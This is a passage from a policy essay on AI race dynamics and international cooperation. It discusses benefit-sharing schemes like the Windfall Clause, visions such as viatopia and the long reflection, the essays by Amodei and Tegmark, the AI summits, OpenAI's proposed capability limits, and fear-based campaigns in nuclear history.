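The argument also fails for anyone who values each extra unit of resources as much as the last. In that case, W is 0.89 whether the total is 1,000 or 1,000,000. Total utilitarians might value resources this way, and so might an AI with an open-ended goal. Trade could help, as Moorhouse suggested, if one party wants to fill the distant galaxies and the others care mainly about Earth. But if two parties want the distant galaxies, or if one comes back for Earth after filling the rest, they would need something other than abundance to avoid conflict.

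The most dangerous time may be just before abundance arrives, when neither side is richer yet and whoever builds superintelligence first may be able to decide how to divide the gains. Rendall and colleagues point out that racing also encourages secrecy, which would make any promise to share harder to check.

Drexler does explain how the transition could happen. In 2018 he thought that governments couldn't yet discuss extreme abundance seriously, so he proposed that unofficial experts from different countries prepare for it, which diplomats call "track two". The experts would start from assumptions that officials already found plausible, such as widespread automation and very cheap solar power, and draft agreements that would still make sense if AI advanced much further. An alternative would then be ready when events gave governments "a hard shove" and discredited their policies.

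Having a draft treaty ready would save time in a crisis. But it would give a government six months from winning a reason to stop only if that government already believed its rival would share, and expected its rival to believe the same of it.

### Making a promise to share believable

Sharing the commercial prize for advanced AI could greatly change how fast companies develop it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies during the period when AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human scientists. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

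The companies race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If speed has no effect on who wins the prize, they take 55 months and the risk falls to 12%. If a rule sets the best common pace for all three, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%.

Gan describes the version without a contest as a lottery, but dividing the prize equally would give each company the same expected payoff and so the same result. In Gan's equations, dividing only half the prize equally has the same effect as making the contest half as decisive. The risk is then 49%, so most of the danger remains.

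These figures illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that the model reproduced them. The contest matters less if companies already take full account of the danger their own research creates, in which case the race carries a 33% risk.

A proposal for sharing AI profits has existed since 2019. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. The rates work like income tax brackets and depend on profits as a share of the world economy:

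| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket to give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company that earned $5 trillion in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion, would owe $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profits. Signing costs little as long as such profits are unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of earning that much every year from 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the expected cost in today's terms at $649 million, about 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They compare the promise to share options, which cost a company little when it grants them but can later be worth billions. Signing early is important because a company that already expects enormous profits has much more to give up.

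O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce inequality and support people who lose their jobs, but they also hoped that spending the money internationally would make countries compete less for AI's benefits. To test whether such a promise could slow a race, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added it to the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which companies gain speed by giving up safety.

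When every company knows how capable the others are, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead divided by "enmity", up to a maximum of 100%. Enmity is how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. A lead of 1 equals the speed a company gives up by being completely safe. If a rival's victory would be half as bad as a disaster and the winner's lead is 0.2, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.2/0.5, or 40%.

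A pledge reduces enmity because part of the prize goes to causes that both companies value, whoever wins. If they value donated money at 80% of what they would get from winning and keeping it, the formulas give these results:

- a pledge of 10% raises the chance of avoiding disaster to 44%;
- a pledge of 50% raises it to 72%;
- a pledge of about 65% raises it to 100%.

The winner benefits too. With a pledge of 65%, its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.87 of the full prize, because it is certain to survive and enjoy what it keeps. But the brackets O'Keefe and colleagues proposed are much too low to produce a 65% pledge. A company earning $5 trillion would give away about 10%, and the average rate would stay below 50% however large its profits were.

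Bova and colleagues found that companies have more reason to sign the promise when the race is more dangerous. The promise would take effect only once every competitor had signed, to stop companies from waiting for others to go first. The researchers call it credible because companies would usually still prefer it to no promise after learning who was ahead.

That covers only the period before anyone wins. Once the winner has built its AI safely, the danger that made the promise worthwhile has passed, and keeping the promise only costs the winner money. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might by then be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

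Governments would find it even harder to bind one another, because no court stands above them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists benefit sharing among the ways to reduce racing between countries, but only as a "soft" commitment, because firm ones are probably technically infeasible. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, agree that sharing could calm competition by making it seem less costly to lose. They compare three things that countries could share:

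- **Computing power and expertise.** These would let other countries build their own AI, but could also spread dangerous capabilities and help a rival catch up.
- **Access to finished AI systems.** This is easier to arrange, but the provider could use the other country's dependence to put pressure on it.
- **Money.** Recipients could spend it as they liked, but it would give them no say in how the technology develops.

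Sharing may work better for recruiting other countries than for calming the leading ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends it mainly to attract countries that aren't at the forefront of AI to a safety treaty. The United States and China would find a promise to share easier to believe if each received something before the race ended, such as computing power on its own territory. But that would also help the recipient race if the agreement collapsed, so *Plan A* would give each side the means to disable the other's new data centres.

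Most recent debate about sharing AI profits has been about sharing them among Americans. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would make AI companies with annual sales above $200 million give half their shares to a public fund, which would pay dividends to taxpayers. The bill is unlikely to become law. The Next Web (2026) reports that Sanders rejected a voluntary offer of 5% of profits as an attempt to buy off the public. OpenAI has since floated a 5% government stake, according to Tom's Hardware.

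None of these plans would make a Chinese official less afraid of losing, and they might not reassure American companies either. If the public owned the same percentage of every company, the other owners would still much rather their own company won, unless they care about what the public receives.

### Keeping options open

Drexler's future requires people to agree only that they want more resources and safety, but other writers have looked for goals that suit people who want different things. One is MacAskill's viatopia, an intermediate state from which society could still reach many very good futures. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know which career to choose but can see that a good education would be useful. Similarly, lost hikers can agree to climb to higher ground before they know which way to go.

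The parties would have to agree on what MacAskill calls "societal primary goods", which are useful to a society whatever its goals. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time.

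MacAskill contrasts viatopia with "protopianism", solving the most urgent problems one by one. He thinks protopianism would fail during the transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems arrive together and people have to choose between speeding up to cure diseases and slowing down to become wiser and safer. But viatopia doesn't settle that choice either. Its goals include both abundance and low risk, so two governments could agree to it and still disagree about how fast to go. Some governments would also object to open debate about values, which could threaten their hold on power.

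The essay doesn't name anyone who would enforce viatopia, and it leaves the details to later essays. Although viatopia is a stage on the way to something else, the proposal still needs an account of how to get there from an AI race.

MacAskill and Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), promoted a more specific version of the same idea, called the long reflection. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, then put off irreversible decisions, such as settling other stars, until people had worked out what is really valuable. Ord suggests that this might take centuries or more, and MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years.

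The parties would have to agree to wait, and keep waiting even when someone could gain a great deal by acting first. Felix Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that this would lead to another race. A group might value being first to settle the galaxy more than the results of the debate. The more likely it seems that someone will break the agreement, the less anyone gains by keeping it. Stocker thinks only an authoritarian government could prevent this.

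Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, also expects a long reflection to require something like a world government. Many small choices add up to changes that are impractical to reverse, so preventing irreversible change for centuries would mean controlling ordinary life. If a small group could veto the end of the reflection, it might never end.

The plan puts security first and reflection afterwards, but Stocker doubts that people can keep the two steps apart. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, and creating one is the kind of decision that was supposed to wait until after the reflection. Using technology to make people more intelligent, so that they reflect better, is another such decision.

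A much shorter reflection would avoid some of these problems. Stocker considers whether a powerful enough computer could do the thinking in days, but people would still have to build it safely, without a race. Another option is to postpone only a few decisions, such as who may claim other star systems, and let everything else change as usual. That would need far less control and would be much more like an ordinary treaty than a new stage of history.

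### A right to leave

Pluralist visions build on Nozick's idea of a framework of separate communities. The parties have to agree that nobody may impose their utopia on others and that anyone may leave their community. A monastery, a socialist commune and a city of software people could all accept these rules while disapproving of one another.

Superintelligence makes the right to leave harder to protect. A community with far better AI than its neighbours could trap its members or conquer everyone else. An enforcer stronger than every community would have to stop it, and nobody could leave that enforcer's territory. Today's states play this role within their borders, but the human beings they govern are roughly equal. Someone could also design digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives are going. To prevent that, the enforcer would have to control what kinds of mind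 anyone may create.

Supporters of pluralism usually hope to achieve it by spreading defensive technology, so that no one becomes strong enough to dominate. This explains only part of how the transition would happen. Pluralism works best if many groups have powerful AI, but that also gives more people the chance to misuse it.

Governments that restrict emigration, or that would lose their best scientists and richest taxpayers, would find it hard to accept a treaty based on a right to leave. They would find it easier to promise not to interfere in one another's territory. But that treaty would protect governments from each other without helping people who want to leave.

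### Agreeing only on what to avoid

Governments could also agree on a list of disasters to prevent without agreeing on what a good future looks like. In his 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people with opposing values often agree on what to do in a particular case but not on the reasons. Some people want to protect an endangered species because it may be useful to humans, some because they think it has rights, and others because they think God made it. They can all vote for the same law, and the debate may go better if nobody insists on settling the reasons first.

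Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied this idea to AI in 2021. They suggested that people who worry about the harms of today's AI and people who worry about more advanced systems could support some of the same policies.

Sunstein also discusses the reverse case, in which people agree on a principle but not on what it requires. For example, people writing a constitution can all support free speech but disagree about which speech it protects. Viatopia resembles this case. Everyone might support keeping options open, but they would disagree about whether a particular AI system closed any off. A ban on training AI above a certain size is more like the law on endangered species, because officials can check whether someone has broken it even if they disagree about everything else.

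To agree to prevent disasters, governments need a list of forbidden actions and a way to measure them. Inspectors could check compliance, and each government could threaten to resume its own work if it caught the other cheating. Unlike the grander visions, this plan can begin immediately. But it doesn't specify a long-term goal, so governments have no basis for deciding when or how to lift the limits. A government that expected the limits to end in ten years might spend those years preparing to win the race that followed.

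Listing possible disasters also does not reduce the advantage of winning. Both sides may agree that losing control of AI would be terrible and still fear each other's victory almost as much. To reduce that fear, each side needs some assurance about what it would keep if it lost.

Sunstein's approach could supply this too. The United States and China could agree that neither will ever receive less than, say, 20% of the income from superintelligence, without agreeing on why. One might consider it fair, and the other might accept it in exchange for safety. They could begin negotiating without agreeing on how people should live or whether artificial minds have rights, though they would still have to find a way to enforce the promise.

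### Who has to want it

Visions that rivals can all accept tend to leave out whatever would make a future exciting, and hardly anyone will campaign to keep humanity's options open. Still, in Karnofsky's ratings, a world of personal freedom scored higher than any of the more specific utopias, which suggests that a broad vision can appeal to people. But people may rate a description highly without being willing to give anything up for it, and nobody seems to have tested whether the idea of viatopia or a long reflection makes people more willing to accept limits on AI.

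How detailed a vision needs to be may depend on who needs persuading. Negotiators mostly need to know what their country would gain, what it would give up and how it could catch the other side cheating. A guaranteed 20% gives almost no picture of daily life, but a finance ministry could estimate what it would pay for. Voters and researchers may need a more detailed vision, though not all of them need the same one.

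Drexler wants policies that the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor could all accept, and he thinks supporters should explain them to each group in its own terms. For example, the same treaty could protect an American's hope of starting a company on Mars and a Chinese villager's hope for a nearby hospital and grandchildren who no longer have to move to the city for work.

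This fails if one side's preferred picture of the future includes defeating the other. An American president who promoted the treaty at home as a way to stay ahead of China for ever would soon have to explain that claim to the Chinese government. Each government can describe the future in its own way, but its rival will hear the description, so the thick pictures also have to be compatible.

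## What positive visions have done in AI policy so far

*Machines of Loving Grace*, published by Dario Amodei in October 2024, is the best-known hopeful essay by the head of an AI company, and it also contains a plan for staying ahead of China. His company, Anthropic, had for years talked much more about risks than benefits, partly because he thinks market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while people's choices can greatly change the risks. He also thinks executives who praise their own technology look like propagandists, and he dislikes those who talk as if they were leading humanity to salvation. He still wrote the essay because he thinks fear is "not enough: we need hope as well". He hoped the prospect of a good enough future could persuade people to put aside their quarrels and face the dangers together.

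### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He doesn't expect it to solve everything at once, because cells take time to grow, some data don't exist yet, and people can refuse to change their habits. But he thinks it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. His estimate assumes that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drive most progress. Scientists make about one such discovery a year, often years later than they could have, and Amodei thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often.

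Doctors could then prevent or cure most infections, cancers and mental illnesses, and people might live to 150. In what Amodei calls a "dream scenario", poor countries' economies would also grow by 20% a year, bringing sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person within 5 to 10 years. He puts the region's income per person at about $2,000 today. At that growth rate, it would take the full ten years to reach $12,400, roughly China's level.

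Amodei is much less sure about politics and daily life, and he describes future institutions in less detail than medicine. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace, since both sides in a conflict can use it. He expects people to find meaning in friendship, sport and difficult projects, but suspects the economy will need a new form that nobody has imagined well yet.

To get there, Amodei proposes an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with every country that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same offer. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed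 and democracy seemed to have won.

The offer to share makes losing less frightening, but only for governments that stop competing and trust the coalition to keep its word. Any other government sees a rival planning to gain military superiority, which gives it a stronger reason to race. A Chinese official could like everything Amodei writes about cancer and still conclude that China must not come second.

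The essay probably didn't change American policy towards China. The United States had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Amodei took the name of the strategy from a forthcoming RAND paper that described much the same plan. Perhaps he made the strategy more appealing to people who care about curing disease, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Tegmark's reply

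Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He argues that developing AI quickly means racing to AGI, that China would race in response, and that both sides would then neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because everyone, even the winner, loses if anyone builds AGI before knowing how to control it. He thinks a race would end this way because researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

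Tegmark calls his own positive vision "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals, such as discovering medicines, preventing road deaths or teaching children. Each country would set safety standards for its own sake, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. AGI would stay off the market, like an unapproved medicine, until its makers could quantify the risk. The nuclear industry already has to do this, and Tegmark puts the current risk of a reactor meltdown below 0.0001% a year. Once the United States and China both had standards, they would have good reason to harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

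Amodei and Tegmark hope for many of the same things from AI, including cures, wealth and better education, and both think these hopes are worth describing. But they disagree completely about whether to race to build powerful AI, because they fear different things. A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that the crux is whether permanent authoritarian rule or loss of control is the greater danger. Amodei considers AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate", so he thinks it matters enormously who builds powerful AI first. Tegmark thinks this hardly matters, because humans would lose control of the AI whoever built it.

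The weak point in Tegmark's plan is that he expects each country to hold back before it has any agreement with the others. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, two equal states in a winner-takes-all race would hold back only if a catastrophe were about nine times as bad as winning is good. One commenter objected that countries can win only by reaching an agreement, which is much harder than staying out of the race. A country may also find it difficult to tell whether a rival is training a tool or an AGI.

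Tegmark doesn't seem to have changed any government's policy either. His institute used the same idea a year later, though, when it called for a ban on superintelligence but not on other AI.

### Amodei turns to the dangers

In January 2026 Amodei published a second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, this time about risk. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. A national security adviser would worry that they might be hostile, work for terrorists or a dictator, or put everyone else out of work. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

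Amodei thinks the political mood had shifted by then from risk to opportunity. He blames some of the least sensible people warning about AI in 2023 and 2024, whose religious tone and extreme demands, he says, made a backlash inevitable. But the shift didn't lead to the careful policies he wanted. American policymakers largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation, which he attributes to the enormous amounts of money at stake. AI is "such a glittering prize", he writes, that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain. He doesn't connect this to his first essay, which had made AI's potential rewards look greater.

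He also rules out stopping AI development. He argues that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that nobody has a way to enforce an agreement with them. Much like Aschenbrenner, he would rather deny them chips for a few years and use part of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

Amodei called for much stricter domestic rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published later in 2026. Anthropic had previously concentrated on transparency laws, which require companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests. He now wanted mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

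Amodei attributes this change to evidence, above all the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He also says policymakers had become more open to action, and he welcomes an executive order by President Trump that moved slightly in the same direction. He thinks the public is worried about real risks, so he rejects the view of some people in the industry that AI just needs better marketing.

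In foreign policy, he still wants a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. New evidence of danger led him to ask for more restraint at home, but he still opposed a general slowdown because he feared falling behind.

### Winning the race and sharing the benefits

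The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The administration promised Americans a "golden age" of prosperity, scientific discovery and security, and set global dominance in AI as the goal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the administration's statement that winning is "imperative" for the United States and its allies.

The plan contains more than 90 actions, including removing regulations, approving data centres faster, selling American AI to friendly countries and tightening controls on chips. It also addresses some dangers by proposing research on controlling AI systems and tests for threats to national security. But other countries appear in it mainly as customers, allies or competitors, and it doesn't describe what China would keep if it lost the AI race.

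This vision mostly accompanied a policy change that had already begun. Six months earlier, on his first day in office, Trump had revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety. The plan gave government agencies specific tasks, and Trump signed orders on data centres and AI exports the same day. But the administration and the AI industry wanted those measures anyway, so the promise of a golden age may have helped win support for them without being the reason they were adopted.

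Three days later, China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. The Chinese government described AI as a potential global public good and promised to help developing countries build up their own AI. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

This sounds much closer to what a losing side would need to hear, but the Shanghai plan doesn't oblige China to share anything specific. China's 2017 national plan also aims to make it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese companies let anyone download some of their best models, which spreads the benefits, but they were doing this before Li's speech and have commercial reasons for it. American officials have about as much reason to doubt China's promise as Chinese officials have to doubt Amodei's.

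### When the rival is the danger

Those who want to develop AI faster also appeal to fear, in their case fear of another country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several examples. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk the technology poses. Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

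According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a country that races avoids rules that would slow its own AI and tries to slow its competitors'. The United States has done both, through deregulation and chip controls. A government that fears a rival therefore has a reason to speed up, though fear of losing control of AI would give it a reason to want everyone to slow down. Many governments probably have both fears, as Amodei does, and a frightening message could strengthen either.

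Chip controls are the best evidence that fear of a rival changes what governments do, because they cost American companies sales, and those companies are unlikely to have asked for them. But governments sometimes put other concerns ahead of this fear. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, although its supporters had argued that America needed the ban to beat China. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

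Companies can also use the rival as an excuse. OpenAI, for example, has argued that copyright restrictions would hurt America in its race with China. Critics suspect that companies use hope in the same way. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks that the promise of imminent AGI distorts many debates about how AI affects society. In *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI proposed rethinking everything from taxes to the length of the working day. Fortune (2026) reported that critics saw these ideas as cover for avoiding regulation. A vision that suits a company's interests can still be sincere and true, but those interests make it harder to tell whether the vision influenced the company's decisions.

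### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four large international summits on AI since 2023. The early ones concentrated on danger and the later ones on opportunity.

| Summit | Danger and opportunity in the declaration | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Begins with "enormous global opportunities", but is mostly about risk, including "catastrophic" harm | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | British and American AI safety institutes, an international scientific report, voluntary government testing of new models |
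| Seoul, May 2024 | Gives safety, innovation and inclusion similar weight | 10 countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 and the EU signed a statement by ministers; China signed neither | Safety promises from 16 companies, a network of safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Mostly about access, work, sustainability and development | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the US or UK | A foundation for AI in the public interest, large investment announcements |
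| New Delhi, February 2026 | Mostly about growth, access and development, with security as one theme among several | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Voluntary projects to share AI tools and knowledge |

The hopeful summits attracted more signatures, but the ones that emphasised danger produced more specific safety commitments. In Seoul, companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such policies. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, just before the deadline set in Seoul, so the promise seems to have affected what they disclosed. Its effect on the models they built is harder to judge, because each company chose its own limits.

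The new American government can explain at most part of the shift towards opportunity. Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, where his vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. But innovation had already become more prominent at the Seoul summit, when Biden was still president and Rishi Sunak, who had hosted the Bletchley summit, was still Britain's prime minister. Trump's government refused to sign the Paris statement but did sign the one in New Delhi. Britain, which had a Labour government by the time of the Paris summit, also refused to sign there, partly because it thought the statement contained too little about national security.

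Commercial competition also increased. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, and OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres. Among the summit hosts, France wanted investment in its AI industry, and India wanted poorer countries to have access to the technology. The disasters that people had feared in 2023 hadn't happened, which may have made preventing them seem less urgent. Four summits are too few to separate these causes, and any of them could have changed the declarations without anyone finding a hopeful vision more persuasive.

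Governments can easily sign a declaration that requires no concessions. In New Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, and the United States signed the declaration anyway. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of cooperation. The comparison suggests that shared fear is a better basis for safety commitments than shared hope, but the evidence is weak because a host that wants safety commitments will naturally talk about danger.

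### A ban that allows the benefits

Signing a warning doesn't necessarily change what people do either. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Elon Musk signed it and launched an AI company, xAI, a few months later. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a separate statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and they kept building more powerful systems.

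In October 2025 the institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which begins with the health and prosperity that AI tools might bring, then turns to the risks of superintelligence. The signatories ask governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories include Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers.

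Mentioning the benefits helps answer the objection that caution means giving up cures. But it doesn't reassure a country that fears falling behind, because the statement, only a few sentences long, doesn't explain how a ban would bind everyone. Critics noticed this at once. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank cited by Roussel and colleagues, argued that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to develop superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment.

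That is a good objection to a ban by one country, but not to one that China also accepted. No leading company stopped working towards superintelligence because of the statement. The statement may have helped make limits on AI a respectable subject. A year later the leaders of OpenAI proposed some limits themselves, but they gave other reasons.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called *An Alien Mind* in September 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* quotes him as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". He said OpenAI was prepared to hold back when necessary, but he didn't announce a slowdown. In November he proposed limits for the whole industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls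 for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They believe AI should give people as much power over their own lives as possible, and they see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They list benefits AI already brings, such as faster scientific discovery and help in finding treatments, and say smarter AI is imperative.

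In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that under the proposal, laboratories would agree on a limit and would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman worry that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

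A common limit might also make a race less tempting, though Altman and Brockman don't emphasise this. If nobody may build AI far above human ability, no company or country can use it to get far ahead of the others. The winner's advantage would be smaller, so each competitor would have less to fear from coming second. This works only if everyone accepts the limit. The proposal is addressed to laboratories, but Altman and Brockman acknowledge that governments increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security.

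An agreement would also need a good way to measure capability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a score of 10 means roughly that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. But reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, can make it much better at difficult tasks without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a far more capable system than the limit was meant to allow.

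There is no sign yet that the proposal has slowed anyone down. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever had already suggested that companies might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year, but no such agreement followed. The best evidence of a different outcome this time would be OpenAI holding back a finished model because it exceeded the limit.

### The Manchester Compact

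On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that countries should agree on one principle, that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of the world's major economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

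Burnham based his argument mostly on the dangers of AI. He said that AI capable of improving itself had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that he mentioned evidence that AI had helped someone attack the computers of Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before. Britain's AI Security Institute had also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and might not work on more powerful systems. Britain created the institute, under a different name, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The summit's emphasis on danger still had a practical effect three years later, because it left behind an organisation that could test AI and advise ministers.

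Burnham announced his plan for a global AI deal in September, before the recent attack and warnings, so they can't explain why he wanted one, though they may have made it more urgent. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported at the time that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. He has also decided to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, so the British government has at least changed how it organises its own work.

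The United States and China, both G20 members, could probably agree to a sentence about human control as easily as they agreed to the New Delhi declaration, especially if it came with promises about beneficial AI. Disclosure and independent checks would be harder for them to accept. A government that reported a serious incident might reveal how advanced its systems were, and one that admitted outside inspectors would have to trust them with secrets its rival wants.

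## What nuclear history shows about fear, promise and arms control

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were just as reluctant to let in each other's inspectors, but they eventually signed treaties limiting their nuclear weapons. People also tried to influence nuclear policy with pictures of the future. A television film showed Americans what a nuclear war would do to them, a president promised the world the benefits of atomic energy, and a sociologist taught activists to imagine a world without weapons. We can compare each picture with what happened next.

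### A film about the end of Kansas City

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and its surroundings. Both sides in the nuclear debate expected it to change minds, according to Overpeck's *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (2012). Campaigners for a "freeze", under which both superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals, organised viewing parties. Conservatives warned of public hysteria, and some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone.

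Researchers found much smaller effects. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) describes a telephone survey on the evening of the broadcast, with 510 interviews before the film and 418 after it. Support for a mutual freeze and views on how likely or how destructive a nuclear war would be didn't change. The one clear change helped President Reagan. The share of people who refused to say whether he or Walter Mondale, a presidential candidate, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% to 58%. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), the published version of the study, calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. The researchers also looked at messages to Congress, the White House and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement.

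With samples of this size, the survey could have missed a shift in support for the freeze smaller than about five percentage points. Support also had little room to grow, because polls in 1982 had already put it as high as eight in ten. But about as many people doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to a freeze.

That doubt may explain why the film changed so few opinions about policy. Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, gave 370 students a questionnaire eight days before the film and again ten days after it. Only those who had watched it became significantly more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harm, but their views on arms control did not change. Those views also depended on what students thought of Soviet intentions and whether they thought America needed more weapons than the Soviet Union, and the film addressed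 neither question. In terms of the race model, the film made catastrophe look worse but did not increase trust in the rival.

The film did affect how people felt and what they said they would do. In a household survey reported in *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) found that people afterwards felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war and had less desire to survive one. But they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film. Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched it, so the weeks of publicity probably had an effect too.

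Other studies give mixed evidence on whether fear discourages action. In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) expected viewers to become less willing to oppose nuclear war, because the film frightened them without offering a clear way to remove the threat. But the 63 students tested before and after the film generally felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards. A University of Connecticut thesis, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, found that watching the film had no effect. In a separate experiment, frightening messages made women more politically active and men less so. The thesis also found that people who felt more in control of political events were more likely to watch, which makes comparisons between viewers and non-viewers less reliable.

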